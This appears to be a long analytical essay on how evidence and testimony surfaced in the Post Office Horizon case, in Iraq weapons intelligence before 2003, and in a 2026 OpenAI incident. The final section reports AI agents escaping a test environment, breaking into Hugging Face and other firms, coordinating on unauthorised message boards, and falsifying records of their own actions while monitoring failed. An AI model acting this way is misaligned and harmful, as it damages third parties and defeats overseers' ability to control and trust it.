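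At the trial in March 2019, the Post Office's lawyers attacked his memory and suggested that he had worked at the "junior level", below about five true specialists. The argument about his seniority failed because Fujitsu's documents described staff at his grade as having detailed knowledge of the system and its source code. Parker disputed parts of that description in the witness box, until the opposing lawyer showed him that he had written it himself.

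Fraser preferred Roll's evidence to that of every Fujitsu witness but one, "by some considerable margin". He did not, however, accept everything Roll said:

- Roll had written that staff "frequently" accessed branch systems remotely. Fraser found that it was not unusual, but could not tell how often it happened. Roll himself accepted that people tend to remember unusual events better than routine ones.
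- Roll had said that pressure to avoid financial penalties affected the support team. Fraser gave this no weight, though he did not disbelieve it, because people experience pressure differently.
- Roll had called the coding problems "extensive". Under questioning he agreed that problems needing a software fix were a tiny fraction of the support centre's work. Both could be true of a very busy centre, but the concession makes his original wording look too strong.

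Roll also corrected his description of his job from "third/fourth line support" to third line. None of this undermined his account of what the software allowed, which was right. He was vague about how often that capability was used, but that is roughly what one would expect of an honest engineer recalling events 15 years later.

### Fujitsu's statements and their corrections

Parker appeared to be a much better-placed witness than Roll. He had worked on the Post Office account since 1997 and by then ran the support centre. In his first statement, in November 2018, he rejected Roll's account of Fujitsu's "actions and powers". After Roll supplied a second statement, Parker corrected his first statement on 29 January 2019.

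When lawyers questioned him that April, Parker said he had meant only that staff did not change branch data frequently. He also accepted that when he signed the first statement, he knew Fujitsu could insert transactions into branch counters. Fraser concluded that Parker had chosen to give the opposite impression.

Parker's correction was incomplete. To find past cases of inserted transactions, his team had searched Fujitsu's error records for several technical terms but left out "RiposteImport", one of the commands staff used to insert them. A colleague ran that search during the trial and found more cases, which the Post Office's lawyers reported in a letter the night before Parker was first due to testify. The lawyers said that most of the new cases concerned card-reader settings or reference data, but three concerned transactions stranded on a terminal.

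Torstein Godeseth, a senior Fujitsu engineer, was the exception to Fraser's criticism, and his evidence changed a great deal under questioning. He had originally written that the counter number would reveal an inserted transaction. He got this from Jenkins and discovered it was wrong only when Parker was preparing his second statement. In the witness box, he agreed that an inserted transaction could look as though the branch had made it. He also said that people with the most powerful permissions could "do an awful lot of damage".

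Fraser found Godeseth truthful and helpful in person but considered his written statements seriously misleading, partly because they left out known problems. Godeseth seems to have been honest but to have relied on other people's information in his statements. Questioning him was far more useful than reading his statements.

The Post Office's independent computing expert, Robert Worden, had also written that he had "established" that Roll was wrong. It later emerged that Jenkins had been one of Worden's sources too. Before the trial, two senior engineers and an expert had contradicted one former employee. But all three relied heavily on Fujitsu's account of its own system, so they did little to corroborate one another, much as GM's written denial added nothing to its engineer's denial.

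The Post Office did not call Jenkins. It said the trial might have turned into an investigation of his role in earlier prosecutions, including some where he had given expert evidence. Fraser did not think this was a valid reason, but he drew no conclusion from Jenkins's absence and gave less weight to what others had repeated from him. Courts can summon an unwilling witness, though Fraser noted that parties to civil cases rarely ask them to.

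### What the error records added

The sub-postmasters obtained Fujitsu's error records through disclosure, the English term for discovery. Engineers had written the records while working on faults, usually with no thought of a lawsuit.

One record concerns a branch where, in November 2007, Horizon logged a sale of $1,000, worth £484, but not the customer's payment. Fujitsu inserted an equal and opposite transaction to cancel the sale. An engineer wrote that the branch was unaware of the problem and that "it's best that the branch is not advised." Two days after a second correction, this one to the Post Office's central accounts, staff noticed that the branch was $1,000 short. A Fujitsu engineer recorded this as a genuine loss by the branch. Fraser found that Fujitsu's corrections had caused the shortfall, and Godeseth agreed that they appeared to have done so.

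This confirmed Roll's account more firmly than any witness could. It dated from three years after he left, so it did not depend on his memory, and it showed an actual change, not just the ability to make one. It also showed that the change was meant as a repair. In another case, in March 2010, Horizon recorded £4,000 leaving one part of a branch's accounts and £8,000 arriving in another. Fujitsu used its correction tool to remove the resulting £4,000 loss.

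The records also contradicted what the helpdesk told sub-postmasters. A bug left a branch at Callendar Square in Falkirk £6,414.46 short in September 2005. By November, Fujitsu had recorded the problem as a software fault. When it seemed to recur in January 2006, the helpdesk told the sub-postmaster there was no system problem.

But the labels on the records could be badly wrong. In November 2013 a sub-postmaster reported sudden losses of up to £8,000. Post Office staff visited and, according to the record, ruled out user error. Fujitsu still closed the case as "no fault in product" and listed the user as the cause.

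Parker used labels of this kind to calculate that Roll had handled few software problems, but he left out several categories that contained them. One excluded case, from 1999, was a discrepancy of more than £1 million, attributed in the record to "a known software error". Fraser gave the calculation no weight. Counting the labels without reading the entries would have made Horizon seem far more reliable than it was.

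The records can't show how often Fujitsu changed accounts, because until 2015 the logs for the most powerful permission recorded only when staff logged on and off. The sub-postmasters' expert counted 2,175 uses of that permission. Parker disputed the figure and expected that nearly all of the uses had left transactions unchanged, but he could not rule out exceptions. Fraser established that secret changes were possible and that some had happened, but not how many there were or how many shortfalls they caused.

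### The public inquiry's powers

The government set up the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry under a retired judge, Wyn Williams, in September 2020. At first it could only ask for evidence, but it gained statutory powers on 1 June 2021 and held its first hearing under them that November (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). By the time it published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, it had heard 298 witnesses over 226 days and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*.

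A British statutory inquiry usually starts by sending a witness a written request that lists the subjects to cover. The witness prepares a statement, often with a lawyer's help, and the inquiry's barristers may then question the witness in public. If a witness refuses, the chair can issue a legal notice requiring evidence, and ignoring it without a reasonable excuse is a crime. A witness who just answers the written request has not strictly been compelled.

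The power is limited because witnesses at these inquiries keep the privilege against self-incrimination. The Attorney General can, however, grant them a form of use immunity, as happened in the Grenfell Tower fire inquiry.

Jenkins sought this kind of protection and did not get it. He still testified for four days in June 2024, after Williams reminded him of his right not to answer. Jenkins said that nobody had properly explained to him the duties of an expert witness. This explanation is convenient, but investigators can check it against the Post Office's correspondence with him. The court had decided the 2019 case without his testimony, and the inquiry mainly asked him why he had given the evidence he did in earlier prosecutions.

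Some of the oral evidence was useful because it ended a dispute. In January 2024 Paul Patterson, Fujitsu's European chief executive, accepted that the companies had known about bugs since Horizon's introduction. He was speaking for Fujitsu rather than from memory of the 1990s, so he was conceding what the documents showed more than adding a new fact.

Angela van den Bogerd, a former Post Office director who had testified before Fraser, was less informative. The inquiry had an email sent to her in December 2010 which said that Fujitsu could remotely add an entry to a branch's account. She said she did not recall it. The email is good evidence that someone sent her the information more than four years before the Post Office's 2015 denials, but her answer does not establish whether she read and understood it.

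### What the inquiry has published, and how long it took

So far the inquiry has published only the first volume of its final report, mainly about the suffering of sub-postmasters and their compensation. Its findings on the software are brief, but Williams wrote that some Fujitsu employees had discovered faults in Horizon before it was introduced. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction*, he also found that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that the post-2010 version sometimes showed gains and losses that were not real.

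The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its detailed conclusions on who knew about remote access or which witnesses were honest, because it is giving people it intends to criticise a chance to respond. It says the remaining volumes of its report will appear together.

The witnesses' fear of prosecution was realistic. Headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* on 30 November and 1 December 2026 reported that police were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed several. The possible offences include perjury.

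Roll's team was changing branch records between 2001 and 2004, so insiders knew about remote access at least 11 years before he described it on television in 2015. Fujitsu's witnesses took another three and a half years to admit he was right. The inquiry gained its power to compel evidence in June 2021, nearly six years after the broadcast and at least 16 years after insiders knew. It questioned Jenkins three years later.

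## Iraq's weapons programmes: defectors believed, scientists disbelieved

Richard Roll volunteered the truth about Horizon while company witnesses denied it. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, by contrast, American intelligence agencies believed a volunteer whose story was false and discounted official denials that were mostly true. They did so partly because Iraqi officials had lied to inspectors for years.

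### How inspectors caught the first denials

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created an inspection body, UNSCOM, with the power to enter any site, copy records and interview people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear weapons. UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

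Iraq declared in 1991 that it had no biological weapons programme. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) describes how Iraq prepared for the first biological inspection that August by cleaning production sites, removing records and inventing cover stories. Iraqi officials then admitted to military research at one site. They said Al Hakam, a desert plant that had made anthrax and botulinum toxin, was meant for products such as vaccines.

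The inspectors suspected Al Hakam because it had air defences, bunker-like buildings and no convincing commercial purpose, but a laboratory found no biological agents in their samples. None of the sites they visited on tips from foreign governments turned out to belong to the biological programme, and nobody had tipped them off about Al Hakam. In 1992 they examined fragments of biological munitions without recognising them, because Iraq had said the munitions were chemical.

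Import records were what finally exposed the programme. Growing bacteria in bulk takes large amounts of nutrient, called growth medium, so inspectors worked out how much was missing:

unexplained growth medium = imports − civilian use − remaining stock

In 1988 Iraq imported far more supplies than its small biotechnology industry could use. UNSCOM confronted officials with this early in 1995, and in July they admitted that Al Hakam had produced biological agents in bulk.

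### What Hussein Kamel added

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995. Iraq then admitted that two more sites had produced biological agents and that it had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with them. It said it had destroyed them all in 1991. It also handed over hundreds of thousands of pages about its nuclear programme, according to the UN Security Council (1995).

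Kamel's defection therefore produced a lot of information before inspectors had learned much from him, probably because Iraqi officials assumed he would tell everything. But the import records had forced Iraq's first big admission a month earlier.

Inspectors questioned Kamel in Amman on 22 August. UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995), the record of that three-hour meeting, shows that the inspectors often supplied the details themselves. When Kamel said there had been very few biological missile warheads, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, suggested 25 and Kamel agreed. He was more informative when another inspector asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents. "Nothing remained," he said, adding that he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons and that no missiles were left.

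He also said that Saddam's Special Guards were hiding two missile launchers in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme, and that weapons staff had taken documents home. However, he gave inconsistent dates for the destruction, and he denied that Iraq had begun a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel, although the Iraqi government had told inspectors about it. Still, he was out of Saddam's reach and intended to oppose him, so he had little reason to play down Iraq's weapons. His disclosure of the launchers and disks also makes it more believable that he was not hiding something bigger.

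President George W. Bush and his secretary of state, Colin Powell, both cited Kamel when arguing that Iraq was a threat. Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed* reported that Newsweek then obtained the record of the meeting, which showed that Kamel had said the weapons were gone. His account could not cover what Iraq did after he left in 1995. But anyone who relied on him for the size of the old programme needed a reason to reject his statement that the weapons no longer existed.

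### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. From early 2000, American agencies received his claims that Iraq had built mobile factories to hide biological weapons production from inspectors. He described seven units and said three had begun production, according to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion.

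In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier assessments had said only that it could have them, and Curveball was the main reason for the change. Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The National Security Archive notes that he relied mainly on information the CIA had obtained indirectly from Curveball.

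The Robb–Silberman commission, which Bush appointed to find out why the intelligence had been wrong, reported in 2005 that the Americans had almost no access to their main source, Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed what he said to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated it in almost 100 reports. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him, claiming that he would not speak to Americans. The DIA's human intelligence service saw itself as a "conduit" and left checking his background to analysts, who could judge whether his story was technically plausible but not whether he had been where he said he was.

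The story may also have grown as agencies passed it on. Five senior German intelligence officials told Drogin and Goetz, who investigated the case for the Los Angeles Times, that Curveball had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. But the commission reported that he claimed to have been present at a production run in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. The German officials had an interest in blaming the Americans. Transcripts of the original sessions might show which account is right. The CIA asked for them less than two weeks before Powell's speech.

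The warnings started early:

- In May 2000 an American official met Curveball for a medical check and noticed that he had a bad hangover. He also spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.
- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile units took. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them.
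- In April 2002 a foreign service said that much of his reporting was probably true but that he sometimes behaved like a typical fabricator.
- That autumn a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. The official added that his service would deny this if anyone asked.

The wall was much more important evidence than a hangover or a breakdown, neither of which makes a story false. It contradicted Curveball's story itself, regardless of anyone's opinion of him.

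At a heated CIA meeting on 19 December 2002, a senior operations officer argued that the agency should not rely on a man it had been unable to vet. An analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated, and she won the argument. The division chief later told the commission that he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, before Powell's speech. McLaughlin remembered no such conversation. The commission could not fully reconcile their accounts, though emails helped it reconstruct some meetings that participants had forgotten. It found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about the doubts.

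### Corroboration that did not corroborate

The analyst's claim of corroboration was wrong. Curveball's account appeared to have plenty of support, but each piece was weak or depended on him.

| Apparent support | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A second asylum seeker's report | He contradicted it in October 2003 |
| A report from a source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | The DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
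| A fourth source's report | It was a single report, and the details are classified |
| Evidence that buildings were where he said | It showed that he knew the sites, not what happened there |
| Contractors' designs for a mobile laboratory | They came from his own description |
| Agreement among several foreign services that he was reliable | They were all judging his reporting |

The DIA never withdrew the fabricator's original report, so analysts began using it again in July 2002. It contributed to Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two meetings to prepare the speech but did not realise the information came from that source.

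An internal CIA memo said that American contractors had replicated Curveball's design and that it worked. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that there were only drawings and no mock-up had been built. Even a working model would have shown only that such a laboratory could be built, and would not have been evidence that Iraq had one.

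The idea of mobile laboratories may even have started with an inspector. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006), a blog post about Leitenberg's research, describes a 1998 conversation in which Scott Ritter of UNSCOM told Ahmed Chalabi of the Iraqi National Congress that he suspected Saddam had such laboratories. If the group's source got the idea from that conversation, he was repeating an inspector's guess as if it were inside knowledge. This is speculative, and it would not explain Curveball's story, because the CIA found no evidence that the group had coached him.

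Documents could also give a false impression of independent confirmation. In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign service sent the CIA three reports about an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers that seemed to confirm the deal. The papers were forgeries, and the earlier reports were based on them. The IAEA spotted the forgery as soon as it examined the papers, a check the CIA could have made months earlier. One paper mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

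### What Curveball stood to gain

The CIA's best guess was that Curveball lied to win permanent asylum. The operations officer had noticed before the war that Curveball was more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement. His reports had also become markedly better over time, and they tailed off once he had permission to stay. This was a good reason to check his story, though it doesn't prove he lied, since a truthful refugee would want asylum too.

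Records and interviews in Iraq disproved Curveball's account after the invasion. His supervisors, friends and family told investigators that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said his office began the secret project. The supposed designers of the mobile laboratories did not know who he was. Travel records confirmed that he was abroad at the time of the alleged accident in 1998. When the CIA finally questioned him directly in March 2004, he could not explain the wall blocking the route he said the mobile laboratories used.

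The agency withdrew his reports that May. Analysts who had argued that the agency should admit it had been duped were forced out of their jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

### The interviews under Resolution 1441

While Powell was preparing his speech, UNMOVIC was trying to question the Iraqis who would have known whether Curveball was right. Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, gave inspectors the right to interview anyone, inside or outside Iraq, with or without Iraqi officials present. Although the resolution bound the Iraqi government, individual scientists could still refuse, so these interviews were formal but not compelled. Proposals to interview AI researchers under international agreements, discussed later, could face the same problem.

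At first everyone refused to be interviewed alone. By 28 January UNMOVIC had made 16 requests for private interviews to 13 people, and none had taken place (IAEA, 2003). That month an IAEA team flew to question one person privately, was turned down, and held the interview with an Iraqi official in the room.

On 20 January the Iraqi government promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records that three people who had refused such interviews agreed to them just before the next round of talks in February. The timing suggests that the government strongly influenced who refused.

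UNMOVIC held its first three private interviews on 6 and 7 February, according to Reuters. One, with a senior scientist, lasted about four hours. Other scientists still insisted on conditions. UN News' *Chief UN monitors in Baghdad for further talks as inspections continue* (2003) reported that a biological scientist came alone but rejected UNMOVIC's terms. In March, a chemical researcher refused to talk without a tape recorder. UNMOVIC had held 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested by the time inspectors left on 18 March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

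Inspectors thought minders and recorders inhibited scientists. But a scientist with nothing to hide might also have wanted a tape, to prove to the security services that he had said nothing disloyal, so asking for one was poor evidence of hidden weapons.

PBS's *Findings of the U.N. Weapons Inspectors in Iraq* reported that UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, said it was hard to rule out undue influence inside Iraq and planned to request interviews abroad. He still considered the interviews useful. Going abroad would have protected a scientist only if his family were also safe. American officials recognised this danger for their own source, Curveball, warning in January 2003 that the family he had left in Iraq would be killed if anyone exposed him.

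### Why true denials carried little weight

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons soon after the Gulf War. It found no evidence of mobile biological factories. Two trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen, although American analysts had taken them for mobile factories and Curveball had said the trailers' parts looked familiar.

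Iraq was right on the central question when it denied still having stockpiles, but some of its other statements were false. Inspectors found 231 illegal missile engines, though Iraq had declared importing only 131, and the total was apparently 380. The Iraq Survey Group also believed that Saddam intended to resume making chemical weapons once sanctions ended.

The scientists' denials carried little weight because they would probably have said the same thing if the weapons had existed, since revealing a secret stockpile would have put their lives at risk. Iraq's earlier lies made the denials even less credible. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concluded that false information in the early years had made it almost impossible for Iraq to remove the suspicion that it was hiding more.

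American analysts went further and treated contrary evidence as proof of deception. Iraq said some aluminium tubes it had tried to buy were for rockets. An American intelligence centre called this "a poorly disguised cover story" for a nuclear programme, but the CIA later accepted that the tubes were probably for rockets. In another memo, CIA analysts reasoned that years of fruitless searches showed the mobile laboratories were well hidden.

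That would follow only if the laboratories existed, and each failed search made their existence less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts were 70% sure the laboratories existed, and that each search had a one-in-five chance of finding them if they did. Ten independent failures would cut the analysts' confidence to about 20%. Real searches were less independent, because a mobile laboratory can avoid several of them in the same way, but their failure should still have lowered confidence.

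### What would have made a denial more informative

Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that the missing weapons might not exist but that Iraq had to provide evidence, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. The most useful denials would have included details inspectors could check, such as where a team had destroyed anthrax, how much, and who was present. Inspectors could then have questioned the team's members separately and tested the ground.

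Iraq had made this harder by destroying weapons without supervision and keeping few records, but some checks still worked. UNSCOM had verified the remains of 24 of the 157 biological bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed. In February 2003 Iraq began digging for the rest and found enough to account for another 104. UNMOVIC judged that even if the last 29 were intact, any biological agent in them would no longer be viable. The dig was much better evidence than another official denial, though it could not show that Iraq had made only 157 bombs.

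Iraq also gave UNMOVIC lists of people who had taken part in the destruction, including some who had destroyed anthrax. The inspectors had to leave before they could interview them. After the invasion, Iraqi scientists told the Iraq Survey Group that they had destroyed anthrax near one of the presidential palaces in 1991. They might understandably not have mentioned this while Saddam was in power, though the omission would have made a true account of the missing anthrax look false.

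## OpenAI: warnings from staff, sworn testimony and the 2026 security breach

UN inspectors could ask Iraqi scientists for private interviews but could not make them agree. The members of Congress who questioned OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2026 could not compel answers either, because they sent letters rather than subpoenas. They and the public learned more from a company that OpenAI's software had attacked, from OpenAI's own reports and from employees who talked to journalists.

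### The exit agreements and the warnings of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox published leaked OpenAI exit agreements. Departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the threat. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI broad power to take equity back. Altman may not have read them closely, but they made his denial less convincing. OpenAI abandoned the policy.

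After the leak, outsiders could not tell whether former employees who had never criticised safety at OpenAI had no complaints or were protecting a large part of their savings.

A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to let staff take concerns to regulators and independent experts without retaliation. The letter was mostly about how staff could raise warnings and gave few details of any particular danger.

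That July, employees alleged more specifically that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model, Whistleblower Network News reported. Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that the company used "illegally restrictive" non-disclosure agreements, according to a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) to Altman.

### Sworn evidence in Musk v. Altman

The best-known sworn testimony about OpenAI comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company over its move towards making profits. Musk had helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit. Lawyers in such a case ask about safety mainly when it helps to show that somebody kept or broke a promise.

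Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, gave a deposition on 1 October 2025. He had been one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever confirmed writing a 52-page memo for the board's independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. More usefully, the lawyers made him explain where his information came from.

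Much of the memo was hearsay. Sutskever said that most of its screenshots had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of her claims with the people they concerned. He said he had believed her, but had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is. Murati may still have been right, and screenshots are some documentary evidence. But a director who counted her and Sutskever as two independent witnesses would have counted some of the same evidence twice, as analysts did with Curveball.

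Whether Altman had misled the board remained disputed. He returned to his job within a week of his dismissal, and in 2024 OpenAI announced that a law firm's review had found that his conduct did not require his removal. The memo's central charge concerned honesty and management rather than a danger in a particular model. It still bears indirectly on safety, because directors cannot oversee a risky technology if the chief executive misleads them.

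The case went to trial in spring 2026. In a letter to Altman on 8 May, the House Oversight Committee (2026) said the litigation had revealed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a share of Altman's family fund. Financial records can confirm holdings like these without relying on a witness's memory.

Brockman's finances are relevant to safety because of his role. Employees later said that he and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times story. His holdings give outsiders a reason to ask about conflicts of interest, but they don't show that money affected any of those decisions.

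### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that carries out long tasks with little human supervision. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation it had conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

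The public did not learn about the events in the order they happened:

| What happened | When the public learned of it | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two employees warned executives about poor monitoring, months before the breach | 29 September | The employees, through The New York Times |
| Agents reached the internet without permission by 26 May | August | OpenAI |
| Security alerts went off on 27 June and 5 July | August | OpenAI |
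| Agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| The agents were OpenAI's | 21 July | OpenAI |
| OpenAI had not noticed for days | 25 July | Unnamed people, through Reuters |
| Agents had also broken into an account at a second firm, Modal Labs | 28 July | Modal Labs |
| About 700 agents had taken part | 26 August | METR and Redwood |
| Agents had attacked a German-language wiki | 4 September | Reuters, partly from unnamed OpenAI staff |

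None of these facts first came out through compelled questioning.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in its own systems, but it did not know which model was responsible, and only OpenAI could confirm that. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

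Koch (2026) and two other advocates, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, object in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. They are right about the order, but OpenAI says it first detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after that. If those dates are right, OpenAI was slow to notice the breach but disclosed it fairly quickly once it had.

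Journalists knew most of this timing a month before the technical report was published. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July Brockman avoided reporters' questions, saying the company was still investigating, and that the next day OpenAI promised a report without giving a date. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) then quoted people familiar with the investigation, who said that an agent had tried to break out around 9 July and that OpenAI had not noticed the attack on Hugging Face until well after it was over.

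OpenAI's report later gave matching dates, so these sources were both accurate and timely. But some of them may not have been OpenAI insiders, since people at Hugging Face or in law enforcement could also have been familiar with the investigation.

### What OpenAI's staff had noticed before July

OpenAI's technical report added the most detail about the weeks before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, which the company had not intended, and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop.

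After a second alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some changes and resumed the tests on 7 July. It acknowledged that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Even a regulator with full legal powers who questioned those leaders under oath on 6 July might therefore have got an honest but wrong answer. The team that had watched an agent in May could have given a better one. Similarly, Boeing's chief project engineer had not heard about the ten-second simulator test that his juniors had written up six times.

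The report is OpenAI's account of its own failure. Its admissions are fairly believable because the company had little reason to invent missed warnings, but reassurances such as the statement that the incident had no effect on customer data need more support. OpenAI said it had hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

### Outside investigators inside the company

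METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how much an outsider can learn with a company's cooperation. Three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

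On their first two visits, the investigators worked mainly from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search meant to catch every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The larger set made these findings much more complete, and a company that wanted to hide something could have refused to provide it.

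The investigators also asked to speak to OpenAI researchers, and nine talked to them voluntarily and in some depth. METR described the researchers as forthcoming. Several said that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI's report confirmed this, though it comes from the same company. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed one another's instructions.

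That was a promising lead from the conversations, but METR could not pursue it under the terms of its access. OpenAI had limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how the company had handled the incident.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR wrote that, apart from the removals it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It also admitted knowing that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in, and said this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Few investigators admit to this pressure, which probably affects anyone who needs a company's permission to return.

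The agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions, a problem that would not arise with old emails. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found mistakes in the model's analysis and could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading.

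The conclusions would be easier to check if OpenAI published the records. According to Fortune (2026), Delangue said he had asked the company to release redacted records. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked for the logs in August.

### What Congress asked for

On 31 July the Republican chair of a House subcommittee and its senior Democrat wrote to OpenAI requesting a briefing on why it had not identified the activity sooner, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. Casar and other House Democrats sent the company 23 questions on 10 August but could not compel answers. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only the Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make AI chief executives testify under oath.

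OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and largely referred Casar to material it had already published or helped others to publish. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He said OpenAI had still not disclosed how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as some reports alleged. It had also not said how often a model used inside the company had exceeded its permitted limits in the past year.

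Casar's complaint about the limits of METR's investigation matches what METR wrote. He was less exact about the alerts. He wrote that OpenAI had allowed its evaluations to continue after both alerts, but OpenAI paused some tests after the second and restarted them two days later.

The open question about internet access soon looked more important. On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked a German-language wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the article appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. If so, people at OpenAI knew about the incident when the company answered Congress, though those who wrote the answer may not have.

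OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured the employees. The employees had accused executives, so the denial did not address their claim. As with Stephen Parker's first statement about Horizon, readers need to check which claim the company was rejecting.

Two senators also asked for answers in September. Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, quoted an OpenAI staff member who had told Time magazine that the breach felt like "a big warning shot" from the outside and had mentioned related incidents inside the company. This one comment gave Blumenthal something specific to ask about. He also objected to changes in OpenAI's models that he said would make similar investigations harder in future.

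Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CyberScoop reported that he accused the company of withholding important details from its technical report. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered either senator.

### The two employees who warned about monitoring

The most important fact missing from OpenAI's reports is that staff had warned executives by email before the breach. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of the New York Times story, reported that two employees wrote to top executives months beforehand, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the company could release the models on time.

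Journalists saw the emails, so the warning and the reply do not depend on anyone's memory. The claim that OpenAI introduced no extra security measures afterwards is weaker, because it relies on anonymous employees' accounts. According to 杨's summary, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. In that summary, he did not dispute the emails.

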